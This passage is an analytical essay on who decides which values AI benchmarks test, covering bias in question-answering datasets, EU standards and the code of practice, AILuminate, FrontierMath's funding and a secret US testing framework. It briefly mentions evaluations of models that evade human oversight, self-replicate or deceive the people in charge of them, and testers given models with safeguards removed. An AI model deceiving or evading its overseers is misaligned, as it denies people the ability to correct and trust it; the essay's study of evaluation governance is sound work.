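A coverage map can show that a suite tests general knowledge without showing whose knowledge it tests. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) looked for this kind of gap by studying 30 papers that introduced popular benchmarks and analysing 20 of the datasets. When a question mentioned a person, place or event, they looked up the details in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia.

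The United States accounted for 56% of the locations in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and Britain for 9%. Of the 15 datasets with enough data on religion, 14 had Christianity or Catholicism among their three most common religions. CommonsenseQA had 179 questions containing "he", "man" or "his" but only 49 containing "she", "woman", "her" or "hers", even where the person's sex made no difference to the answer.

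Whether such figures count as a gap depends on what the suite is compared with. A suite that matched the world's population would have far fewer American questions, but one that matched the users of an American product might not. BoolQ's questions came from Google searches, so its makers could say they tested what people asked. That defence doesn't work for CommonsenseQA, whose makers could have used "she" as easily as "he".

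Kraft and colleagues suspected that a lack of diversity among the benchmarks' creators caused the skew, but could not test this. Of the 29 papers whose benchmarks involved human annotators, 17 gave no demographic information about them, and none reported their age, gender or ethnicity. The datasets' sources are another possible cause, and one that is easier to see. Many of the datasets draw on Wikipedia, which has well-known gaps, and one took its passages from history articles and reports of American football games.

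### Every checklist is also an agenda

A checklist can reveal that a value is missing from the tests only if the people who wrote the checklist included that value. The EU's list of capabilities and tendencies has no entry for privacy, energy use, the treatment of data workers or animal welfare. Prandi and colleagues mapped test questions to this list, so they could not have discovered that any of these was missing, even with ten times as many questions.

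Other lists have different blind spots:

| List | A gap it can reveal | A gap it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The EU code's capabilities and tendencies | Evading human oversight | Energy use |
| Barres and colleagues' features of organisations | Work that needs a colleague's approval | Stereotypes about social groups |
| Kraft and colleagues' traits of people and places | Facts about Africa | Self-replication |

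Whether a gap shows up also depends on how finely the list divides a subject. The EU list has separate entries for AI systems that collude and AI systems that conflict, so a suite that ignores both gets two zeros. It has only one entry for discrimination. BBQ has more than 54,000 questions under that entry, so the map shows discrimination as thoroughly covered, even though none of the questions are about caste. If the list had separate entries for caste, race and religion, the map would show a zero for caste.

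The procedure for writing a list can also exclude values that people dispute. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks against 46 quality criteria, such as whether the makers define what they test. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users, and scored only criteria on which they and their interviewees agreed. They discussed the more context-dependent considerations separately. This is a sensible way to produce scores that people will accept, but like Springdale's custom of unanimous votes, it leaves out a value that one group cares about and another rejects.

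Even a long list contains only what its writers have thought of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested known risks with predetermined prompts, while only two looked for dangers nobody had anticipated. If the people who write lists and those who make benchmarks read the same research, they will tend to overlook the same things.

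Coverage maps do more than replace one group's priorities with another's. If six benchmarks contain no questions on self-replication, that is true no matter who checked or why. The choice of list affects which gaps people notice and how serious they seem, but not whether the gaps exist. The main danger is assuming that a suite with no gaps on one list has no gaps at all.

### Rival lists, open nominations and published refusals

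The easiest way to detect a missing value is to check the same test suite against several lists of risks or needs, written by people with different interests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts the risks of AI agents into ten categories and rates how well benchmarks cover each one. It rates coverage as high for unsafe tool use but only moderate for direct misuse. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) starts from the needs of public bodies, whose decisions can affect citizens' rights.

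A gap that appears on several independent lists deserves more attention than one that appears on a single list, but the lists often aren't independent. Emmerson and colleagues, for example, linked benchmarks to risks using the MIT AI Risk Repository, which compiles earlier lists. Another project that used the repository would probably find similar gaps, so the agreement would add little evidence.

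A reader can also search benchmarks for a concern without using a list. Diddee and colleagues' tool takes a description in ordinary words and finds related questions in more than 20 benchmark suites, usually in about five seconds. It finds far fewer examples for "programming in Go" than for "programming in Python". According to an AI judge, about 89% of its first 20 results were relevant for broad topics, but only 56% for specific uses such as winter gardening tips. An empty search may therefore mean that the tool missed relevant questions, and the reader still has to think of what to search for.

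Open nominations can bring in concerns that neither the curator nor the reader has thought of. Yu and colleagues recommend portals where outsiders submit newly discovered failures and receive credit when a benchmark includes them. Emmerson and colleagues publish their code and data so that others can add benchmarks or change how they map to risks. But writing a good test takes time and skill, as the volunteers behind AnimalHarmBench found, and the curator still decides what to accept. *BetterBench* has a public channel for submitting benchmarks and disputing scores, though disputing a score is easier than changing the criteria behind it.

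A curator could go further and publish a register of rejected tests. It would list each proposal's date, the value concerned, the proposed test, the decision and the reason, and ideally what would change the decision. A reason such as "two graders disagreed on 40% of the answers" gives the proposer a specific problem to fix or challenge, whereas "out of scope" leaves unclear who set the scope. Yu and colleagues recommend the more modest step of stating in each benchmark which risks it leaves out. Only about a third of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed discussed such limits.

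A register would supply much of the evidence that claims about nondecisions usually lack. A proposal shows that somebody wanted the value tested, the attached test gives others something to try, and the stated reason for a rejection may identify the barrier. If one curator rejects a test that another accepts, researchers can compare the two decisions. However, somebody would have to answer every proposal, and curators may need to withhold details of tests that involve dangerous knowledge. Curators could also give polite reasons that hide the real ones, although a pattern of vague refusals on one subject would still be informative.

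Of these remedies, rival lists are the most useful for finding a gap, and a register is the most useful for explaining it. Neither would reveal a proposal that people never made because they expected a refusal. Researchers know that the AnimalHarmBench team decided to drop speciesism only because the team described the decision, which a developer's register would not have shown. To find similar cases, researchers would have to ask people which tests they considered proposing but didn't, and why.

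## Standards bodies and official codes: who writes the list and how outsiders can object

Standards bodies have rules on who may propose, comment and vote, whereas a company that runs its own evaluation suite does not have to answer anyone who proposes a new test. The European Union relies on such bodies, and on an official code of practice, to turn its AI Act into instructions companies can follow. These documents set out the risks a company has to look for, and so which values it needs tests for, but they seldom name a benchmark.

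### From request to approval

The standards concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or mark exams. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, and their joint committee on AI is JTC 21. Companies don't have to use the standards, but if a company follows an approved one, authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

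The table combines CEN-CENELEC's rules for joint committees with the European Commission's account of its own role:

| Step | What happens | How a value can drop out | How an outsider can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission says what the standards must cover | The request omits it | Go through one of four EU-funded groups that the Commission consults |
| Proposal | JTC 21 votes on a new project, with one vote per country, and both organisations' technical boards approve it | No country proposes it | Persuade a national body |
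| Drafting | A working group of experts writes the text by consensus | Experts omit or soften it, usually without a vote | Join the working group |
| National position | Each national body consults its own "mirror" committee | It is a minority view in every country | Join a mirror committee |
| Public enquiry | National bodies comment and vote on the draft | The drafters reject the comment | Comment through a national body |
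| Formal vote | National bodies accept or reject the final text | It is too late to add anything | Persuade national bodies to vote no |
| Approval | The Commission checks the standard against the law and publishes a reference to it | The Commission accepts the gap | Ask a government or the European Parliament to object formally |

The public enquiry is the only step when anyone can read and comment on the draft. Before that, CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with participating bodies, so an outsider cannot tell whether a working group rejected a value or never discussed it. A public register of rejected proposals would show the difference.

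National positions can hide a widespread concern. Suppose a third of the experts in every mirror committee want a standard to require separate results for disabled people. If each committee adopts the majority view, no country supports the requirement at the European level, so it appears that no experts wanted it.

The Commission's checklist for approving a standard also favours accuracy over dignity or fair treatment. It calls for tests that are reproducible and can show compliance objectively, and dignity and fair treatment are harder to test that way. Calling for such tests is reasonable, since a company needs to know whether it has passed. But the effect fits what Schattschneider called the mobilization of bias, even though nobody wrote the checklist to keep those values out.

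In October 2025, after long delays, CEN and CENELEC shortened the process for some AI standards. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. If the vote at the public enquiry is positive, there is no formal vote, and any comments from the enquiry are held over for the next version of the standard.

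An outsider who notices a missing value during the enquiry can therefore change the first version only by persuading enough national bodies to reject the whole draft. This is close to the take-it-or-leave-it offer in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Rejecting the draft means further delay, so a national body that wants standards soon has reason to accept one with gaps. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and they wanted the standards ready by the end of 2026. But companies may follow the first version for years before a second one replaces it.

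### Evaluations that sound like standards

A developer's own evaluations go through none of these steps. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies still talk about these evaluations as if they were standards, and so borrow the authority of standards without having earned it.

Abdu and Jacobs follow NIST, the American standards agency, in defining a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, which experts develop and a recognised body usually approves. People accept standards partly because they trust the experts and partly because the procedure is supposed to give affected groups a hearing. In most industries, engineers agree on a standard and then test products against it, but AI developers publish tests before anyone has agreed on a standard, and the tests then take its place.

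The comparison makes an evaluation seem neutral, expert and equally valid for everyone. It also makes the company that wrote the evaluation look like an authority on its subject, whether child safety, elections or discrimination. A political question, such as which stereotypes matter most, then looks like a technical one that the company is qualified to settle.

Their evidence is mostly public statements. On its safety page, OpenAI described itself as "leading the way in safety" and mentioned industry-wide standards for protecting children alongside its own evaluations for bias. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes AI benchmarks, called benchmarks "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". These quotations show how people in the industry talk, but not that any regulator mistook a company's evaluation for an agreed standard.

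One of Abdu and Jacobs's main examples even supports the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and much less developed than the testing of aircraft and cars. He was conceding that AI evaluations did not yet deserve the authority of standards. Abdu and Jacobs read his testimony as an argument for delaying regulation and funding more technical research, and they may be right about its effect.

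Their argument is more convincing about the choice of tests. Nobody has agreed on which evaluation suits which purpose, so a company can choose the ones that make it look good. Baack and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in launch announcements, where most benchmarks appeared in only one developer's releases. A company that wants the presumption of conformity cannot choose its tests this way, because it has to follow the standard that the Commission approved.

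Abdu and Jacobs note that industry has long had an outsized role in standards bodies, and that powerful firms have pushed for complicated standards to burden smaller rivals. From the 1980s, some companies also formed small consortia that worked faster because they skipped wider deliberation. Abdu and Jacobs therefore doubt that making evaluations more like standards would be enough. They want people to agree on standards through procedures that represent the public as well as companies, and to do so before anyone writes the evaluations.

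### Who sits on JTC 21

The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli gave a reason to doubt that consensus makes standards neutral. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), they studied the private organisations that write international rules for products and financial reporting. They argued that these organisations settle real conflicts of interest, and that the winners tend to be those who learn about proposals early and present a single position. European firms often did better than American ones in product standards because a European country usually has one national body that represents it internationally, whereas the United States has many that compete.

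Büthe and Mattli mainly compared firms from different countries, but their explanation also applies to consumer groups. The right to comment gives a group little influence if it hears about a draft late and has nobody in the national delegation.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) tried to find out who sits on JTC 21. The organisation, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other websites because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list. It found 143 people:

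| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the committee members who advertised their membership online. The full committee had more than 200 experts, and those who advertise their membership may differ from those who don't. But the European Commission (2025) agreed at the time that industry supplied most of the participants, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

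The Commission later gave different figures to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed, or companies' staff may have been less likely to answer. How the experts were categorised could also explain the whole difference. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample counted as independents, industry's share would fall from 55% to 38%.

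Consultants are hard to classify because they do not have to disclose publicly who pays them. Small firms are also hard to classify. About 200 people registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, and the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) listed Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, among the civil society groups.

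Head counts are also a poor measure of who does the work. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the subject closely and at most five wrote the standards. A large company can join the national bodies of several countries where it has offices. Another expert described people from seven countries who made similar points and turned out to have the same line manager.

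National committees matter most in the votes, and civil society is weaker on them. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society made up two of the 89 members of the British committee and 4% of the French one. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation's leader must present the position agreed by its national committee.

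The EU pays four organisations to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms in standardisation. They can take part in discussions but cannot vote, though some have gained influence in other ways. Small Business Standards leads the working group that handles the standards on risk management and quality management, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental coalition ECOS is less active, and according to the Commission it seems mainly to monitor the work. As a result, few people on this committee actively press for attention to energy use, just as few do inside AI companies.

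Money is part of the difficulty. The Commission's average yearly grants range from €366,000 for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, and these cover all standards work, most of which has nothing to do with AI. One non-profit's expert said it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude the companies that make AI systems and lose their technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to ban such experts, but it doesn't justify withholding their employers' names. The Commission said it did not have those names. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants are also not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use information from meetings.

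The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and thought the European Commission's review of finished standards was meaningful, but she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

### A definition of risk that left people out

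An objection inside JTC 21 has restored a value at least once. The dispute concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations should manage AI. An expert who worked on both the international and the European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it. A Microsoft employee edited both the international standard and the matching European project.

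The international standard deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a recruitment system unfairly rejects disabled applicants. A company that manages risks to itself could keep using the system if it saved more money than lawsuits were likely to cost. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts as a risk even if it never costs the company anything.

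Experts on JTC 21 objected, and the committee agreed to review the text line by line and depart from it where European law required. The Commission also ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because of how the standard defined "risk". ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) adds that JTC 21 declined to develop two other key standards jointly with the international bodies.

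The argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that big companies welcomed such delays because they preferred to keep the work at the international level. That is possible, but the objectors caused part of this delay, for a good reason.

The objectors succeeded because they could cite the Act's wording and because the Commission could refuse to approve the standard. According to the same expert, nobody had challenged the definition at the international level, where no such law applied. The objectors were also defending a value that legislators had already adopted. Someone who wanted to add a value the Act does not mention would have had a much weaker case.

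Even a good definition of risk does not guarantee a fair system, because standards usually prescribe a process. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who worked on standards for a long time, gives the example of a rule that requires companies to follow certain steps to find and reduce bias in their data. A company could complete every step and still sell a system that discriminates.

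### Discrimination in the EU's code of practice

For general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, the Act provides for a code of practice rather than the harmonised standards that cover high-risk systems. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the law. The strictest part applies to the most capable models, whose providers must assess and reduce "systemic risks". One of the most disputed questions in the drafting was therefore which risks count as systemic.

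In September 2024 the European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead work on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. Companies that make general-purpose models had their own workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory saw this as privileged access, though the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) shows that the experts later planned additional workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models.

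The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also complained that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting of the EU's AI Code had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

The place of discrimination on the list changed over four versions:

| Version | How it treats discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Large-scale discrimination is one of six systemic risks |
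| Second draft, December 2024 | Fundamental rights appear among "additional risks for consideration" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Discrimination and privacy are on an optional list |
| Final code, July 2025 | Non-discrimination is an example that companies must draw on when they look for further risks |

Accounts differ on when the code began to rank risks. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* says the first draft already had two tiers, while others date them to the second. They agree that the code became weaker on lower-tier risks. The third draft relabelled that tier from "additional" to "optional", implying that companies could ignore it.

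According to DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft*, the first draft named respect for EU law and values, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights, as a guiding principle. A value can evidently remain among a document's principles while being dropped from the list of things companies must assess.

Civil society groups objected quickly to the third draft, which came out on 11 March 2025 and was open to written comments only until 30 March. CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission's executive vice-president, protested that the draft had also made measures against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary. CAIDP, a policy group in three of the code's working groups, said that the draft was moving further from the spirit of the Act.

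The dispute was about how to read the Act. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) says that the drafters appeared to count a risk as systemic only if it is caused by a model's high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. CDT considered this too narrow because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and one of its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

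The Act's text also supports the drafters' reading, because it defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. An old, weak model can discriminate as easily as a new one, and Ren and colleagues found that scores on most bias benchmarks had little to do with general capability. By contrast, helping someone build a biological weapon takes knowledge that weak models lack.

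The harm from discrimination depends on how many people a model affects as well as how advanced it is. One employer using a biased model can unfairly reject a few hundred applicants. If thousands of employers use the same model, the same applicants may be rejected everywhere they apply. The definition covers effects that can spread at scale, so CDT's reading is at least as plausible as the drafters'. The drafters' narrow reading oddly removes a value from the strictest rules because that value does not depend on how advanced a model is.

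The final code partly reversed the change. Discrimination is not among its four named systemic risks, which include cyberattacks and loss of control. But companies that sign have to consider it again, because it is on the same list of examples as non-human welfare, privacy and the two kinds of abusive images in the letter.

The objections probably contributed to this change, since it came within four months and addressed several of the complaints. But no public record shows why the drafters made it, and they may also have worried that a court would find the third draft inconsistent with the Act.

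### The energy exemption

The Act requires providers to keep information on the energy their models consume, including during development. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code appeared to exempt providers from this requirement in some circumstances, and suggested that the Commission amend the code.

The Commission answered that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. The complaint led to an inquiry, in which the Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

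On the Commission's account, it had to accept or reject the code as a whole. Rejecting it over one exemption would have left companies without any code, which would have been bad for everyone. But the Commission had also appointed the people who led the drafting and followed their work for months, so it had chances to influence the text before the single vote at the end.

The Ombudsman closed the inquiry in October 2026. European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the result. The Ombudsman could only encourage the Commission, not order it, because the Ombudsman has no power to rewrite the code. The episode still brought energy reporting into the open, because an elected politician named the gap and the Commission had to give a reason for leaving it.

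### What fines add to a list

The code has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules behind it. The Commission can now demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through experts it appoints, and order providers to reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

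These powers make it matter much more whether a risk is on the named list. A company that signed the code and never tested its model for help with cyberattacks has plainly broken a commitment. But for discrimination, a company does what the code asks if it considers the risk and records why it thinks the risk is not systemic. The Commission would then have to show that this reasoning was wrong before it could act. Enforcement may therefore widen the gap in testing between the four named risks and the rest, since companies will spend their testing budgets where a failure is easiest to prove.

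The code does not limit what the Commission can investigate. Companies have to obey the Act even if they refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, so the Commission could evaluate a widely used model for discrimination. It would choose the tests, which would give it more control over the agenda than anyone who worked on the code had.

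Outsiders have few ways to make the Commission use this power. The Act lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain to the Commission's AI Office, and an official panel of scientists can alert the office to a systemic risk. A group that represents job applicants has to persuade one of those companies, the panel or the office itself. Once a risk is named, officials also need a usable test for it. Prandi and colleagues found almost nothing in six popular benchmarks on several capabilities in the EU's list, so a fine could depend on evaluations that developers and officials still have to invent.

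### AILuminate, an industry consortium's list

Companies can also agree on a list among themselves. MLCommons, a consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, released version 1.0 of its AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024. The working group included staff from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, researchers from universities such as Stanford and Columbia, and some civil society representatives.

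AILuminate covers twelve hazards. Four involve crimes: violent, non-violent and sex-related crimes, and the sexual exploitation of children. The others are weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content, and unqualified advice on subjects such as health, law, money and elections. A model answers thousands of prompts, many of them secret, and other AI models judge whether each answer breaks a written rule. The model's grade depends largely on how often its answers break the rules compared with those of a reference group of models.

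An earlier version of the benchmark, from April 2024, named thirteen hazards but tested only seven. MLCommons said it had left out several important hazards because they were not yet feasible to test. Version 1.0 added tests for privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content and specialist advice, and included elections under specialist advice. Feasibility was therefore a real reason for the delay, and naming the untested hazards may have helped ensure that someone later wrote tests for them.

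The method still excludes some values. AILuminate judges one answer at a time, so it can catch a model that insults an ethnic group but can miss unequal treatment, which often shows only when somebody compares answers. A model might write a warm reference for Maria and a slightly warmer one for John, and both would pass. To detect this, MLCommons would need pairs of prompts and a different scoring rule, in addition to putting "discrimination" on the list.

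Some omissions have more to do with the benchmark's purpose. It measures what chatbots say, so it doesn't cover energy use or the pay of people who label data. The hazards on the list can also embarrass a company or get it sued, which probably made it easier for rivals to agree on them. A shared test of those hazards is still useful to buyers, and it is harder for one developer to skew in its favor than a test of its own.

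### What it takes to get a value back

The routes differ greatly in what they demand of an outsider:

| Route | Cost and expertise | Time | Did an objection restore a value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European standard | Fees, travel and close to a full-time job, plus technical and procedural knowledge | Request in 2023, drafts still unfinished in late 2025 | Yes, harm to people stayed in the definition of risk |
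| EU code of practice | Staff time, with legal and technical knowledge | Eight months from first draft to final text | Partly, for discrimination |
| AILuminate | Time in a working group, and skill in writing and checking prompts | Eight months from seven tested hazards to twelve | Tests were added, but no known objection prompted them |
| Complaint to the Ombudsman | No fee, but legal knowledge | Sixteen months for the complaint about JTC 21 | No |

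The code was the easiest binding or nearly binding list to change, but only during drafting. Advocates got "non-human welfare" into it through comments and meetings over those eight months. A standard takes longer and needs people who can attend meetings for years, but objectors can vote on the text, and the Commission must check the result against the law.

Timing seems to have mattered more than the strength of the complaint. The experts who rejected the international definition of risk, and the groups that protested against the third draft, objected while somebody could still change the text. A clear legal requirement supported the politician's complaint about energy, but the code was already finished, and the inquiry ended only in encouragement. Under the shortened procedure for AI standards, someone who first sees a draft at the public enquiry will have much the same problem of objecting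 late.

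## Third-party evaluators: whether independence widens the range of values

Somebody who cannot get a value onto an official list can still test for it, or persuade a third-party evaluator to do so. These evaluators include universities, non-profits, testing companies and government institutes. People often call them independent, which can mean four different things:

- Funding: the developer does not pay for the test of its own model.
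- Access: the developer cannot decide what the evaluator may examine, or see the evaluator's secret questions.
- Publication: the evaluator can publish its results without the developer's consent.
- Topic: the evaluator decides what to test.

Independence in funding, access and publication makes an evaluator's results easier to trust, but an evaluator can test a value that nobody else has chosen only if it is free to choose its own topics. Suppose a government gives an evaluator its own budget, guaranteed access to every model and freedom to publish, but tells it to test only whether models help with biological weapons. Its reports may be excellent, but they will not cover discrimination. Yet critics mostly ask who paid and who saw the answers, as they did in a well-known dispute over a mathematics benchmark.

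### FrontierMath and its sponsor

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which models such as GPT-4 scored less than 2%. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, as Fortune (2025) reported.

A contractor for Epoch complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known OpenAI was funding the benchmark. Epoch then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch was holding back. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed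 OpenAI's permission to share the problems or name its sponsor.

Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. It then named OpenAI, but did not explain until January who owned the problems and who could see the answers. The contract only partly explains this silence. It allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them never heard this. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied to the post that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with the mathematicians.

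A developer that has the answers to a test can train its model on them. Branford and Kraft note that OpenAI's promise not to do so was only verbal. OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide o3's development, and there is no public proof that it did. Besiroglu pointed to the 50 held-back problems as an independent check on scores. But Epoch was still finishing that set when it published its clarification, so the set cannot have been a full check on the December score.

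Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", because OpenAI could not stop Epoch from publishing a disappointing score. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and reported about 10%, compared with OpenAI's 25%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since OpenAI had used more computing power and Epoch had changed the set of problems, but Epoch's result still gave new information to readers who had seen only OpenAI's.

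Epoch promised that in future it would tell contributors and the public about sponsors and data access from the outset. This addresses the concealment but does not change who owns the problems, and OpenAI had already commissioned another, harder set.

Epoch seems to have chosen mathematics itself, since it describes seeing a need for such problems and approaching several possible funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI, and the dispute was not about that choice. But developers will pay to have mathematics tested, because a high score is good publicity. The volunteers behind AnimalHarmBench, by contrast, went a year without funding to finish it. A sponsor can therefore narrow the range of tests just by choosing which proposals to fund, without telling an evaluator what to do.

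### Testing a model before its release

Before a release, usually only the developer has a copy of the model, so outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test it. The European Commission can legally demand access to models, but American evaluators mostly rely on voluntary agreements.

The main government evaluator in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the former AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had made such agreements in 2024, and the centre renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

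The centre still concentrates on security threats. NIST (2026) explains that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can also find information that the safeguards would otherwise block. Experts from other agencies take part in the testing, some of which is classified.

Private evaluators are also specialised. METR, a non-profit, mainly measures how much work a model can do on its own, and Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people in charge of them. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that no other report on its website had needed such approval.

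An evaluator that hopes to test a company's next model has a reason to avoid subjects that would embarrass the company. If it did so without being told to, that would be an example of Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions. However, there is no good public evidence that pre-release evaluators have dropped a topic for this reason.

METR and Apollo specialise in dangers that their founders already considered neglected, and a government centre with a national-security brief will test for threats to national security. These evaluators would probably choose much the same subjects if developers had no say, so their narrow range of subjects is not evidence of developers' influence. Epoch accepted limits on what it could disclose in return for money, but those limits concerned its sponsor's name, not its topic.

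The clearest documented case of an anticipated reaction is still the decision to drop speciesism from AnimalHarmBench, made by a team that had no early access to lose. If a team with no contract gave up a topic because it expected a refusal, evaluators with contracts may do the same. Researchers could check this by comparing the topics an organisation tested before and after it gained early access. An email showing that an evaluator dropped a proposal in order to protect its relationship with a developer would be stronger evidence.

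### A framework the public cannot read

The American government has gone further by allowing officials to keep the rules of its own testing secret. On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered" and allows officials to classify the benchmarking process used to make that decision.

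White House officials finished the voluntary AI testing framework at the start of August. They did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies joined a meeting to review it on 4 August. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calling the secrecy "baffling".

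The developers could therefore influence the rules for testing their own models, while groups that might have asked for other subjects to be tested could not read those rules. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts.

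The non-profit Protect Democracy had already sued for the text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government first released 132 pages of records, which Marcus found almost empty of substance (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). It then declined to release the key documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

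Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October. Officials found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. One record was the seven-page framework. Another 28 were messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government's grounds for withholding the records included national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential advice.

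Some secrecy is easy to defend, because attackers could learn from a spy agency's test of hacking skills, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could keep a model just below it. According to Esposito and Zhang, publishing a benchmark's test items makes it less valid, but publishing its procedure makes it more valid. By this reasoning, the government could keep its questions secret and still publish the subjects it tests, who chose them and how an outsider can propose another.

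Without even a list of subjects, outsiders cannot draw a coverage map or apply the four tests for a nondecision. The framework probably has no test for discrimination or energy use, which would be normal under an order about security. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials rejected a proposal for a wider range.

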